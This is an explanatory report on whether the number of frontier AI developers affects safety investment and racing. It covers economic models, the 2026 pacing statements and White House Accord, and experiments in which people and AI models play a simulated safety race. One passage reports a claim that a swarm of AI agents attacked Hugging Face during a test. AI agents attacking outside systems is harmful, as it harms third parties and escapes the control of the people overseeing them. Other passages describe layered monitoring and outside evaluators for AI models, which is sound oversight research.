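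If stakes differ, the developer with the largest stake pays for all the shared research. With stakes of 10, 6 and 6, the first developer funds 10 units, which is more than either of the others would pay for. If the two smaller developers merged and had a combined stake of 12, the merged company would fund 12 units and the former leader would stop paying. A merger can therefore increase shared research even if it does not involve the leader, but only if it creates a larger stake than any single developer had before.

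Free-riding explains why developers fund too little safety research, but not why they would keep the results secret. If five developers each have an independent 2 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.6 per cent. If one of them finds a method that halves its own risk and keeps it private, that chance falls to 8.7 per cent. If it publishes the method and all five use it, the chance falls to 4.9 per cent. A developer that fears a rival's catastrophe as much as its own therefore gains from sharing the method, as long as doing so does not help rivals win customers.

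*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that companies probably do too little exploratory safety research because it has high upfront costs and because others share the benefits. It recommends public grants and suggests that if a law required AI companies to carry insurance and they got it through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, they would in effect be joining a shared safety research venture. The mutual would collect contributions from companies that would otherwise leave the research to others.

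### Selling safety to customers

A developer can charge its customers for a safer product, though it cannot charge its rivals for safety research. Nikita Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* models one provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms. In Tsoy's example, the firms are travel agencies whose AI chatbots might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelled bookings. When this happens, the agencies lose reputation or pay fines, but the provider does not.

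The provider moves first and decides how much safety training to give the model. It then negotiates a fee with each firm separately. Each firm can add safety training of its own, and finally the firms compete for customers. A firm's accident costs per unit sold are

h/Eᵝ, with E = k + nᵖ.

Here h is how costly accidents are, k is the amount of data the firm uses for its own safety training, and n is the amount the provider uses. E is the effective amount of safety training the firm's product has received. The exponent β measures how quickly training reduces accidents. The exponent p is below 1 because the provider's general data suit a travel agency less well than the agency's own.

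Competition makes the firms spend more on safety than they would if they maximized their joint profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals. But each additional firm leaves the others with fewer sales over which to spread the cost of safety training, so each trains its model less. The provider, however, gains more from improving its model as the number of firms grows, because one improvement serves them all. Tsoy finds that E therefore falls at first as firms join and later rises.

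In one calculation from the model's formulas, using illustrative inputs, E is 65 with two firms, 50 with seven and 57 with twenty. With two firms, the provider adds nothing beyond the model's basic safety and the firms do all the extra training. With seven, the provider does all of it. The number of firms at which E starts rising depends on the inputs, which nobody has measured.

The provider may still invest too little, because bargaining gives it only part of what its safety work is worth to the firms. The firms might gain by jointly paying for more safety work, but each negotiates its own fee, so they can again free-ride on one another. Shifting existing liability for accidents from the firms to the provider would not help, because the provider would recover the cost through higher fees. New liability could raise or lower investment, since it makes safety more valuable but reduces everyone's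 profits.

None of these firms is a frontier developer, so the fall and rise do not show what happens when a fourth company starts training frontier models. Tsoy sketches an extension with several providers, where it is costly for firms to switch between them. Competition among the providers then lowers fees but does not change safety investment. If so, the number of frontier developers would not affect this kind of safety, at least while customers are tied to their supplier.

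The model also assumes identical firms and an AI system that does not drive any of them out of business. More importantly, it covers errors such as bad advice and offensive answers but not catastrophes. Competition can increase spending on preventing these errors because someone bears the loss from each one and can compare products. A company gets no feedback from a catastrophe that has not happened yet, and its customers cannot buy protection from a disaster at another company.

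### Learning from a rival's release

A developer can also learn about safety from its rivals' mistakes. Choi and colleagues model this with two firms, each of which either releases its system now or tests it privately first. The private test never flags a safe system as unsafe, but it may miss an unsafe one.

Suppose a safe system earns 1 per period for a firm with the market to itself, and an unsafe one loses 1 before the firm withdraws it. Each of two firms has a system with a 55 per cent chance of being unsafe, and a perfect private test. Releasing now loses 0.10 on average, so the firms would do best jointly if both waited and then released only safe systems. But if both systems are safe, a firm that releases first keeps 80 per cent of the market instead of 50 per cent. If the systems are so similar that their risks have a correlation of 0.9, both are safe about 43 per cent of the time.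 The head start is then worth 0.13 on average, more than the 0.10 loss, so both firms release too early.

If the risks are independent, both systems are safe only 20 per cent of the time and the head start is worth 0.06. Neither firm would release alone. But if one expects the other to release, the two will share the market and each will bear only half of the expected loss, or 0.05, so releasing is worthwhile. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out. Both firms would prefer that both wait, and each releases only because it expects the other to.

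The opposite can happen when private tests are less reliable. Suppose the systems are either both safe or both unsafe, the chance of danger is 60 per cent, tests catch three-quarters of unsafe systems, and the first firm to release keeps 55 per cent of the market. If only one firm releases, it earns just 0.02 on average, while the other watches the result and earns 0.18. If both wait and rely on their tests, each earns about 0.07. The firms' joint profit is highest when only one releases, but neither does, because each would rather wait and learn from the other's release.

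Choi and colleagues call this outcome insufficient entry, but it is insufficient only for maximizing the firms' joint profit. If the harm to the public is large enough, and the two periods matter about equally, society does best when neither firm releases early, so free-riding on a rival's experiment can protect the public. Choi and colleagues suggest making firms liable in proportion to the harm, reducing the advantage of going first, and encouraging different technical approaches. If fear of missing out drives the race, they think regulators may need to assess a system's risks directly before its release.

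This model has only two firms, so the effect of adding a third is unknown. More rivals would mean more experiments to watch, but also more firms that might take the market first. The model also leaves out spending on safety, which Choi and colleagues name as the natural next step. The result about similar systems may apply to shared research. If developers adopt the same safety methods, their systems become more alike, which makes a premature release more likely in this model. A good enough method would, however, make that release less dangerous.

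### What developers share and what they keep

Frontier developers publish much of their thinking about safety. Anthropic's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* explores how the company might argue that more dangerous future models are safe, and Google DeepMind has published its Frontier Safety Framework. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists both in its study of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. It notes that none of the work it cites on safety cases for alignment had been through formal peer review, probably because the field moves so quickly. Rivals can therefore read this work for free, but they have to check it themselves.

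In September 2026 Anthropic published a report in its series *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (cited in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, 2026). Such reports help rivals if the same people might try the same methods against them. Developers also give away some tools for protecting products, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a model released in 2025 that other companies can download and use to screen content (cited in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

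Some developers fund outside safety research. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Amazon's statement that it funds academic alignment research through its research awards and centres with the University of Southern California and MIT. Amazon also says that it publishes its own findings at safety conferences. In 2023 the Frontier Model Forum announced an AI Safety Fund, with money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. The fund started with a little over $10 million, which Anthropic alone would earn in under an hour and a half at its August 2026 revenue rate. Free-riding would predict such a small fund, although developers may spend far more on research they do themselves and then publish.

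*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds some evidence that companies and universities published less AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind. These figures cover all AI research, and safety papers may have fallen less. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations for research on the safety and reliability of generative AI than the leading universities they were compared with. If one of these companies stopped publishing, outsiders would lose work they could not easily replace, partly because they lack access to the strongest models.

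Developers have several reasons to keep findings private. A paper that explains how to get past a safeguard helps attackers as well as defenders. Publishing a software flaw often favours defenders because the maker can fix it, but Shevlane and Dafoe argued in 2020 that this cannot be assumed for AI research. Safety findings may also reveal how a company trains its models. Publishing capability findings would weaken the incentive to race in Gan's model, but a leader that did so alone would lose its head start. Work that improves both safety and performance is therefore the hardest to share, even though rivals would be most eager to adopt it.

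### Whether shared findings help careless developers

Some people object that safety research can make a race more dangerous. If a published method makes systems safer, developers may respond by going faster, much as a driver with better brakes might drive closer to the car in front. The *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, an interactive model from the AI governance research centre GovAI, explores this with a breakthrough, known to every company, that can align many AI systems with little loss of performance.

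Whether the objection holds depends on what the research changes. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues can illustrate this. In the version used here, no team knows anyone's capability, capabilities are spread over one point, and enmity is 0.625. One published method is assumed to halve the danger that remains at any level of precaution. Another is assumed to halve the speed a team loses by taking precautions. The table gives the probability of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas with these changes.

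| Published method | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 68% |
| Halves the remaining danger | 50% | 50% |
| Halves the speed lost to precautions | 0% | 36% |

With two teams, the method that halves the danger raises the risk from 20 to 50 per cent. Dropping a precaution still gains a team as much speed as before but now adds only half as much danger, so both teams drop all their precautions. With five teams, the method lowers the risk, because they already take so few precautions that they have little left to drop. The method that makes precautions slow teams down less lowers the risk in both cases, because teams gain less speed by dropping them.

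These are extreme cases, since the teams in this model respond only to each other and choose once. In Gan's model, a faster race cancels roughly a quarter to a third of the benefit of more productive safety research, so the research still reduces risk. But research alone does not end the race in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where the threshold of safe capability rises steadily as safety work progresses. An equilibrium in which companies race remains even if the threshold rises almost as fast as they can develop AI.

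Another version of the objection is that developers may adopt safety research unevenly. Suppose researchers show that frontier models need a new and expensive set of tests. Careful developers slow down to run the tests, while careless ones skip them and pull ahead. The careless developers attract more investment and use their better models to speed up their own research, so the gap widens. Although the research was sound and available to everyone, it moved the lead to the developers least likely to apply it. This is more likely when there are more developers, because only one has to be both careless and close enough to take the lead.

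This argument applies mainly to findings that add work or expense. Even careless developers have a reason to adopt a method that takes little work or money, or one that also improves the product. The argument also depends on how much the extra care slows a developer down. The leading developers have so far had similar capabilities despite differing in caution, which suggests that the slowdown has been modest, though it could grow as tests become longer. Keeping the findings secret would leave the danger in place and deprive careful developers of a method they would have used.

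The strongest reply is that a rule can make every developer adopt an expensive test, which removes the advantage of skipping it. Researchers must design the test before a regulator can require it. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which introduced the GovAI tool, says safety research is plausibly extremely important but may not be enough without attention to how developers use it and who governs that use. Without a common rule, the safest findings to share are those that make careful development faster.

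## Whether a larger group can agree to slow down

Developers could agree on a common rule themselves instead of waiting for a law to impose one. Economic theory suggests that agreement gets harder as the group grows.

The classic argument that larger groups find it harder to act together comes from the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Each member of a large group gets only a small share of what the group achieves, so each has less reason to contribute, and organising the group costs more. Olson expected large groups to act together only if someone compels the members or gives them a private benefit for joining, such as the insurance that some trade unions offer.

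Policing an agreement also takes more work in a larger group. If developers check one another, the number of pairs grows faster than the number of members, though a single outside inspector would need only one inspection per developer. False accusations are also more likely in a larger group. Suppose each developer has a 10 per cent chance each year of being falsely accused of cheating, and one accusation is enough to end the agreement. The chance that it ends by mistake within a year is 19 per cent with two developers and 47 per cent with six.

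### When cheating pays

The temptation to cheat grows with the group too. Economists usually show this with N identical firms that agree to keep their prices high. At the agreed price the firms together earn 1 in each period, so each gets 1/N. A firm that cuts its price slightly takes every customer and earns the full 1, but only for one period. The others then stop cooperating for good, prices fall to cost, and nobody earns anything. Let δ (delta) be a firm's patience, meaning what a payoff of 1 in the next period is worth to it now. Keeping to the agreement is worth

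(1/N)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = 1/(N(1 − δ)),

and cheating is worth 1. The firm therefore keeps to the agreement if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/N.

A period here is the time rivals need to notice the price cut and respond. The last column of the table gives the longest delay at which the agreement still holds, for firms that value 1.20 a year from now the same as 1 today.

| Firms | Each firm's share | Patience needed | Longest delay before rivals respond |
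|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 3.8 years |
| 3 | 1/3 | 0.67 | 2.2 years |
| 6 | 1/6 | 0.83 | 1 year |

By this measure even six AI developers could keep an agreement, since they release new models every few months and can test each other's models. But several of the textbook's assumptions fail for AI. In the price agreement, a cheater's extra profits stop as soon as the others react. A developer that secretly trains for three months is still three months ahead when its rivals find out, and it can use the better model to speed up its own research. The textbook also assumes that firms expect to compete forever, but a developer that expects one decisive system within two years has little future cooperation to lose.

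Ending cooperation may also be a less credible punishment for cheating among AI developers than in a price-fixing cartel. A price war costs the firms money, while a resumed AI race endangers everyone, including the developers who resume it, so a cheater may doubt that they would. Because developers have different interests, a pause that preserves the leader's position may be unacceptable to the company in third place, and the agreement lasts only if its least patient member is willing to keep it.

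Two other differences make a slowdown easier to agree on than prices. A developer that cheats does not take every customer, so it gains less than a firm that undercuts its rivals in the textbook model. Cheating also raises the developer's own risk of catastrophe, a risk that firms in a price agreement don't face.

### An agreement under shared danger

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* studies that shared risk in a contest between two firms that can observe and respond to each other. Each firm continuously chooses a speed between 0 and 1. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. There is no danger while neither firm is above the threshold. Once either firm exceeds it, a disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen at any time, and the risk grows with the distance above the threshold. A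 firm that pauses above the threshold remains dangerous until the threshold catches up.

Firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by moving along the threshold at speed g. A firm's profit grows at rate α (alpha) as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β (beta) as its rival's rises. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so each firm's profit grows at a rate of 1 if both race and 0.5 if both pace themselves. Racing therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β), or 0.5, to the growth rate of profits, and each firm weighs this gain against the hazard. Because the hazard rises during a race, Fudenberg and Koh convert it into an equivalent constant rate.

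If that rate is below 0.5, both firms do better by racing, and no agreement to pace can last. Between 0.5 and (1 − g)α, which is 1 in this example, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Above 1, pacing is still an equilibrium but all-out racing is not, because a firm with a slight lead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

In the middle range, the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. Fudenberg and Koh consider a case with a hazard of 0.9 and one firm slightly ahead. If the leader expects its rival to catch up and then pace, it slows down and both stay safe. If it expects the rival to race regardless, slowing down earns it about 1.5 per cent less than racing, so it races too. Firms in this range can also sustain an agreement by threatening to race forever after any breach.

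Because the firms count only their lost profits, a risk that is low for them may be far too high for the public. They could agree to slow down more easily if they also counted the harm to others. If capabilities are already far above the safety threshold, the leader in this model keeps racing even when the hazard is high, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

The model so far assumes that firms see each other's progress immediately. To allow for unreleased models, Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model and releasing it. A firm that breaks the agreement can then race unseen for that long and build a lead that remains after the others find out. In the middle range, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. Under their formula, with the example's values and a constant hazard, the longest delay at which pacing survives is three times as long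 at a hazard of 0.75 as at 0.6, and seven times as long at 0.9 as at 0.6. When the hazard is above 1, pacing can survive any delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who work inside the companies could shorten the delay.

The model has only two firms, so it does not test whether a third would make agreement harder. If its profit formula is extended to three firms, the result depends on how much the extra rival's progress would reduce a firm's profits. Suppose it reduced them as much as the first rival's does. In a three-firm race, each firm would gain 2 from its own progress and lose 1 to each rival, so racing would not raise anyone's profits. The lower cutoff would fall from 0.5 to zero, and firms that could see each other's progress would have a reason to pace even when the danger was small. If two rivals together reduced a firm's profits only as much as one does, the cutoff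 would stay at 0.5.

### Small groups and safety norms

In *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, LaCroix and Mohseni (2020) simulate 100 AI researchers in groups of different sizes, up to 20. Each researcher either gives up some payoff to follow a norm of responsible research or ignores the norm. If too few members of a group follow it, everyone in that group may lose part of what they have. Researchers tend to copy those with higher payoffs.

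Smaller groups always favour cooperation in this model, because one member's choice is more likely to decide whether the group succeeds. Suppose half of all researchers follow the norm, a group succeeds if at least half its members follow it, and each member loses half of what they have if the group fails. By the model's formulas, one member's choice decides the outcome 50 per cent of the time in a group of three and 21 per cent of the time in a group of 15. In the group of three, following the norm is therefore worthwhile if a member gives up less than 25 per cent of what they have to do so. In the group of 15, the limit is about 10 per cent.

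LaCroix and Mohseni conclude that separate agreements within small, independent groups may work better than one universal set of principles. But their groups are laboratories and university departments, and each is harmed only by its own failure. If one frontier developer causes a catastrophe, it also harms a group of three others that were careful. Preventing catastrophe may require every developer to comply with a limit, and LaCroix and Mohseni find that cooperation is less likely when a larger fraction of the group must cooperate for it to succeed.

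Two of LaCroix and Mohseni's other conclusions apply more directly to frontier developers. Researchers in their model respond to perceived danger, so a group that underestimates the danger may fail to cooperate when it should. LaCroix and Mohseni also advise starting with a few modest demands, because people may reject a whole package over one part of it.

### What developers have agreed so far

Developers have agreed most widely on the least demanding measures. Each company that signed the Seoul commitments writes its own safety framework. In a statement on the Paris summit that followed, Anthropic welcomed such commitments but asked governments to enforce openness about the companies' plans. The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement also sets no common pace. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett had proposed a stronger agreement, under which developers would test their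 models for dangerous capabilities and coordinate a pause when a model failed.

In July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed by employees of AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. It described intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan, and more than 1,300 people had signed by September. The statement was not binding, but John Schulman, another signatory and the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, thought it would help establish common knowledge that developers might need to coordinate. Such knowledge could matter in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a firm slows down only if it expects its rival to do the same.

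Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further on 12 September. He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face during a test. He proposed three steps:

- Every frontier company would give outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices.
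- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its rivals. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that leaders of the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Three days later, *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that companies were also privately discussing a new safety body.

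On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, has an internal team check the monitoring, brings in an outside auditor or evaluator, and has an independent board committee oversee the rest. The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." President Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify one method of testing.

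Excluding Nvidia, which makes chips, the Accord covers five of the leading American model developers. Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

The signatories have since accepted deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that each company would form its internal team and hire an auditor by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. These deadlines make it easier to see which companies are falling short, but they don't limit how fast a company may develop its next model.

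Several companies asked for more on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the frontier. Under the speed limit, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that a qualified agency could extend the wait, and that regulators could block training or release. Anthropic had also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks.

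Hours later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Laboratories would have to prove their safeguards work before crossing each threshold. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global pact on human control of AI, and that no new laws had passed eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

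### Why there is still no speed limit

The number of leading developers does not seem to have been the main obstacle to an agreement to slow down. Five of them signed the Accord within 17 days of Amodei's essay, though this is weak evidence about a speed limit because an undemanding agreement is easy to sign. But Anthropic and OpenAI, which held the top two places on Epoch AI's index in November, have not announced a limit between themselves either. A bilateral limit would also let Google, only months behind, overtake both, so having a close rival would discourage even a group of two.

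Verification is a more serious problem. A company can keep its strongest model private, and the Accord lets each company work with a different auditor who may use different tests, so two clean reports would not show that two companies had kept to the same pace. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any agreement on pace, and Anthropic has begun working with them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, embedded evaluators help only if rivals learn what they see, because rivals cannot respond to a breach they don't know about. One evaluator working across all the companies would make their reports easier to compare and would keep the number of inspections from multiplying as the group grows.

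Disagreements over safety standards and regulation have also mattered. Anthropic's and OpenAI's proposals both tie further progress to proof of safety, but someone would have to decide how capable a model may be before its developer needs stronger safeguards, and Diario TI notes that Amodei gives no values for his thresholds. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that Anthropic's standards are anywhere near high enough, and argues that its strategy of leading the race to set an example also encourages others to race. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture because large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and small firms cannot. Amodei's proposed law would cover only frontier companies, which answers part of that objection.

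A larger group may find it harder to overcome disagreements about the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a developer that believes the danger is below the lower cutoff would rather race than keep any agreement. A larger group is more likely to include such a developer. Even if developers reach a compromise, Amodei warns that some useful forms of coordination are legally challenging and need government support. He also argues for a law instead of promises, because a single company that refuses to comply could endanger the public.

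Developers outside an agreement limit how much its members can promise. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. If American developers waited 90 days at each new generation and Chinese developers were not delayed, three generations would erase their average lag of about seven months. In practice, the waits would delay Chinese developers somewhat, because they partly depend on American releases. Amodei also wants to keep export controls on chips.

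Bringing Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai into an agreement with the five American developers would raise the number of pairs of developers from 10 to 36, but the patience required by the textbook condition would rise only from 0.80 to 0.89. Getting the American and Chinese governments to let inspectors into their countries' laboratories would be harder, and it would be necessary even if each country had only one developer.

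## Experiments with people and AI models in simulated races

Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model slow down only if they expect their rivals to do the same. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people behave in a similar position. Each participant played a company racing against one other company, and in every round both chose between safe and unsafe development without seeing the other's choice.

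### A race for £2

A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half. Each choice also earned experimental money immediately, and the amount depended on what the rival did.

| Player's choice | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it averaged nine rounds and nobody knew which would be the last. The player in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

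The winner, or both players in a tie, then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a player who chose unsafe in three rounds out of nine had a 20 per cent risk. The loser faced no risk and kept the money from the individual rounds.

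Domingos and Han used maximum risks of 10, 60 and 90 per cent. The table gives a player's average earnings, calculated from the game's rules, in a race of average length if each player makes the same choice in every round.

| Player and rival | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Unsafe against a safe rival | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
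| Safe against an unsafe rival | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

When the maximum risk is 10 per cent, two players who are always unsafe earn more than two who are always safe, so private and joint interests don't conflict. At 60 and 90 per cent, both players do better if both are safe, but a player whose rival is always unsafe still earns more by being unsafe too. Players can also mix safe and unsafe moves. One unsafe move is enough to beat a rival who is always safe, and in a nine-round race with a 60 per cent maximum, it carries a risk of under 7 per cent.

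The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Of 471 recruits, 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test of the rules. Participants received £2 for about 20 minutes and a bonus of up to £5 that depended on their choices.

### People followed their rivals

In May 2024, before collecting any data, Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and people's attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict their choices in the race. The results supported neither prediction. From the second round on, participants chose the unsafe option 56 per cent of the time at both levels of risk.

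Domingos and Han added the 10 per cent condition after seeing how people behaved in the first two. The unsafe share there was 64 per cent, and the difference between risk levels is statistically significant in a simple comparison. But South Africans made up 69 per cent of this low-risk group and 23 per cent of the group with a 60 per cent maximum. The difference is no longer significant in a model that adjusts for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

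The clearest pattern came from analyses that Domingos and Han had not planned in advance. A player's odds of choosing unsafe were about 2.4 times as high when the rival had just chosen unsafe as when the rival had just chosen safe. For example, a player who chose unsafe half the time after a rival's safe choice would do so about 70 per cent of the time after an unsafe one.

The size of this effect depends on the statistical method. For players whose own last move was safe, one method gives an increase of about 90 per cent in the odds of an unsafe move after a rival's unsafe move. Another, which allows each pair to have its own general level of recklessness, gives an increase of only about 33 per cent, slightly short of statistical significance. The second figure may be too low, because a pair can become reckless by copying each other.

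The evidence that falling behind made people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe, each step a player was ahead cut their odds of choosing unsafe by about a quarter, but this effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After a player's own unsafe move, being ahead was associated with slightly more unsafe play. One likely reason is that unsafe moves put players ahead, so the leaders included many people who were already inclined to take risks.

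Participants who began with an unsafe move also tended to choose unsafe more often later. These are associations, and the experiment did not randomly assign anyone a lead or a reckless rival. An unsafe choice always earned 1.4 units more in the round, so some people might have chosen it even without competition. Because no one played alone, the experiment does not show how much of the unsafe play the race caused.

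### AI models in the same race

A month later Domingos and Han, with a larger team, published *Humans Are More Diverse*, which put AI models in the same two-player game. The main comparison covers seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with 60 players for each model. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56 per cent of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 per cent, Claude Opus 5 33 per cent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 per cent. The three Google models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent.

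GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human average, but its behaviour was different. The team sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns, and people used all eleven. About half of GPT-5.4-nano's sequences fitted none of them. All of Claude Opus 5's sequences fell into two patterns, both starting with two safe moves. Each model tended to repeat a narrow set of strategies, while people differed from one another.

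The AI models also differed in what they responded to. In a statistical model that predicts a player's next move, the rival's previous move carried 48 per cent of the weight for people, 51 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 4 per cent for GPT-5-nano. GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on how far ahead or behind it was. Even for people, the prediction was right only slightly more often than a coin toss, so most of the reasons for individual choices remain unexplained.

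Instructing the AI models to adopt the boldest attitude to risk instead of the most cautious raised their share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's measured attitude to risk had almost no relation to how they played.

It is also uncertain how well the models understood the game. The team checked this on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. In another test, the team replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. The story told around the game then changed Qwen's moves when P meant safe but not when Q did, although a player that understood the race would have ignored the letters because the rules were identical. The models in the main comparison may understand the game better, but the team did not run the same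 check on them.

### Three, four and five companies

The team also ran races with three, four and five companies, using only the two OpenAI models. Every company in a race was a copy of the same model. The team ran ten races for each combination of model, group size and risk level, or 180 in all.

Adding companies changes the incentives. If all the companies play safe and tie, each gets a smaller share of the prize, while a company that pulls ahead alone still wins all of it. When everyone plays safe, each company's payment per round also falls, from 1 in a group of two to 0 in a group of four and −0.2 in a group of five. The third column of the table, calculated from the game's rules for a nine-round race, shows the maximum setback risk at which a company no longer gains by being unsafe in every round while the rest stay safe.

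| Companies | Share of a tied prize | Risk needed to deter one reckless company | GPT-5-nano, unsafe choices | GPT-5.4-nano, unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 52% | no matching run | no matching run |
| 3 | 33 | 69% | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 25 | 78% | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| 5 | 20 | 83% | 21.9% | 84.0% |

The rules thus make unsafe choices more tempting as the number of companies grows, but neither model chose the unsafe option steadily more often. GPT-5-nano chose it more often with four companies than with three, then less often with five. GPT-5.4-nano already chose it more than 80 per cent of the time with three companies, so there was little room for an increase.

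GPT-5.4-nano had chosen unsafe about 55 per cent of the time in the two-player races, much less often than in the three-player races. The two sets of runs also used different payments and prompts of different lengths, so the team does not attribute any of the differences between them to group size alone. A larger group of real developers would be more likely to include an unusually reckless one, but copies of one model tend to choose alike, so adding copies does little to raise that chance.

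With no instruction about risk, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 20 per cent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33 per cent when it was last. GPT-5.4-nano's choices hardly changed with its position. With instructions to be bold, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option more often when it was leading or tied than when it was last, probably because the boldest copies had already taken the lead.

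All the human data in both papers come from two-player races, so neither experiment tested people in a larger group.

### Laboratory markets with more firms

For decades, economists have varied the number of competitors in a different kind of experiment. Typically, each participant runs a firm and decides how much to produce, and the market price falls as total output rises. A firm that produces less gives up sales but keeps the price up for every firm. This restraint helps the firms and hurts customers, but it resembles a developer's decision to slow down, because one firm makes the sacrifice and its rivals share the benefit.

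Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004), in *Two are few and four are many*, found that firms competed less in markets of two than in markets of four. Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018), in *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*, combined the results of earlier experiments and ran two of their own with 368 participants. They found that tacit collusion, in which firms compete less without an explicit agreement to do so, fell as the number of firms rose from two to three and again from three to four. Earlier work had not been able to confirm the second drop.

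More time helps two competing firms learn to limit their output, but apparently doesn't help four. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth had the same firms compete for 1,200 rounds, whereas most such experiments stop after a few dozen. Pairs of firms gradually learned to limit their output. No group of four did so permanently, and the average output of these groups stayed above the level at which each firm does best given what the others produce. AI developers release major models every few months, so a race of several years might contain only ten or twenty such rounds, which is probably too few for even two rivals to learn restraint by trial and error.

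Talking may be a faster way to reach cooperation. *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012) compared experimental markets in which firms could and could not communicate. Communication raised profits for every number of firms tested, but the gain did not rise or fall steadily with that number. AI developers can talk to one another and do so in public, so experiments without communication probably understate their chances of cooperating, although antitrust law limits what they can discuss.

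### Is it the number or the incentive?

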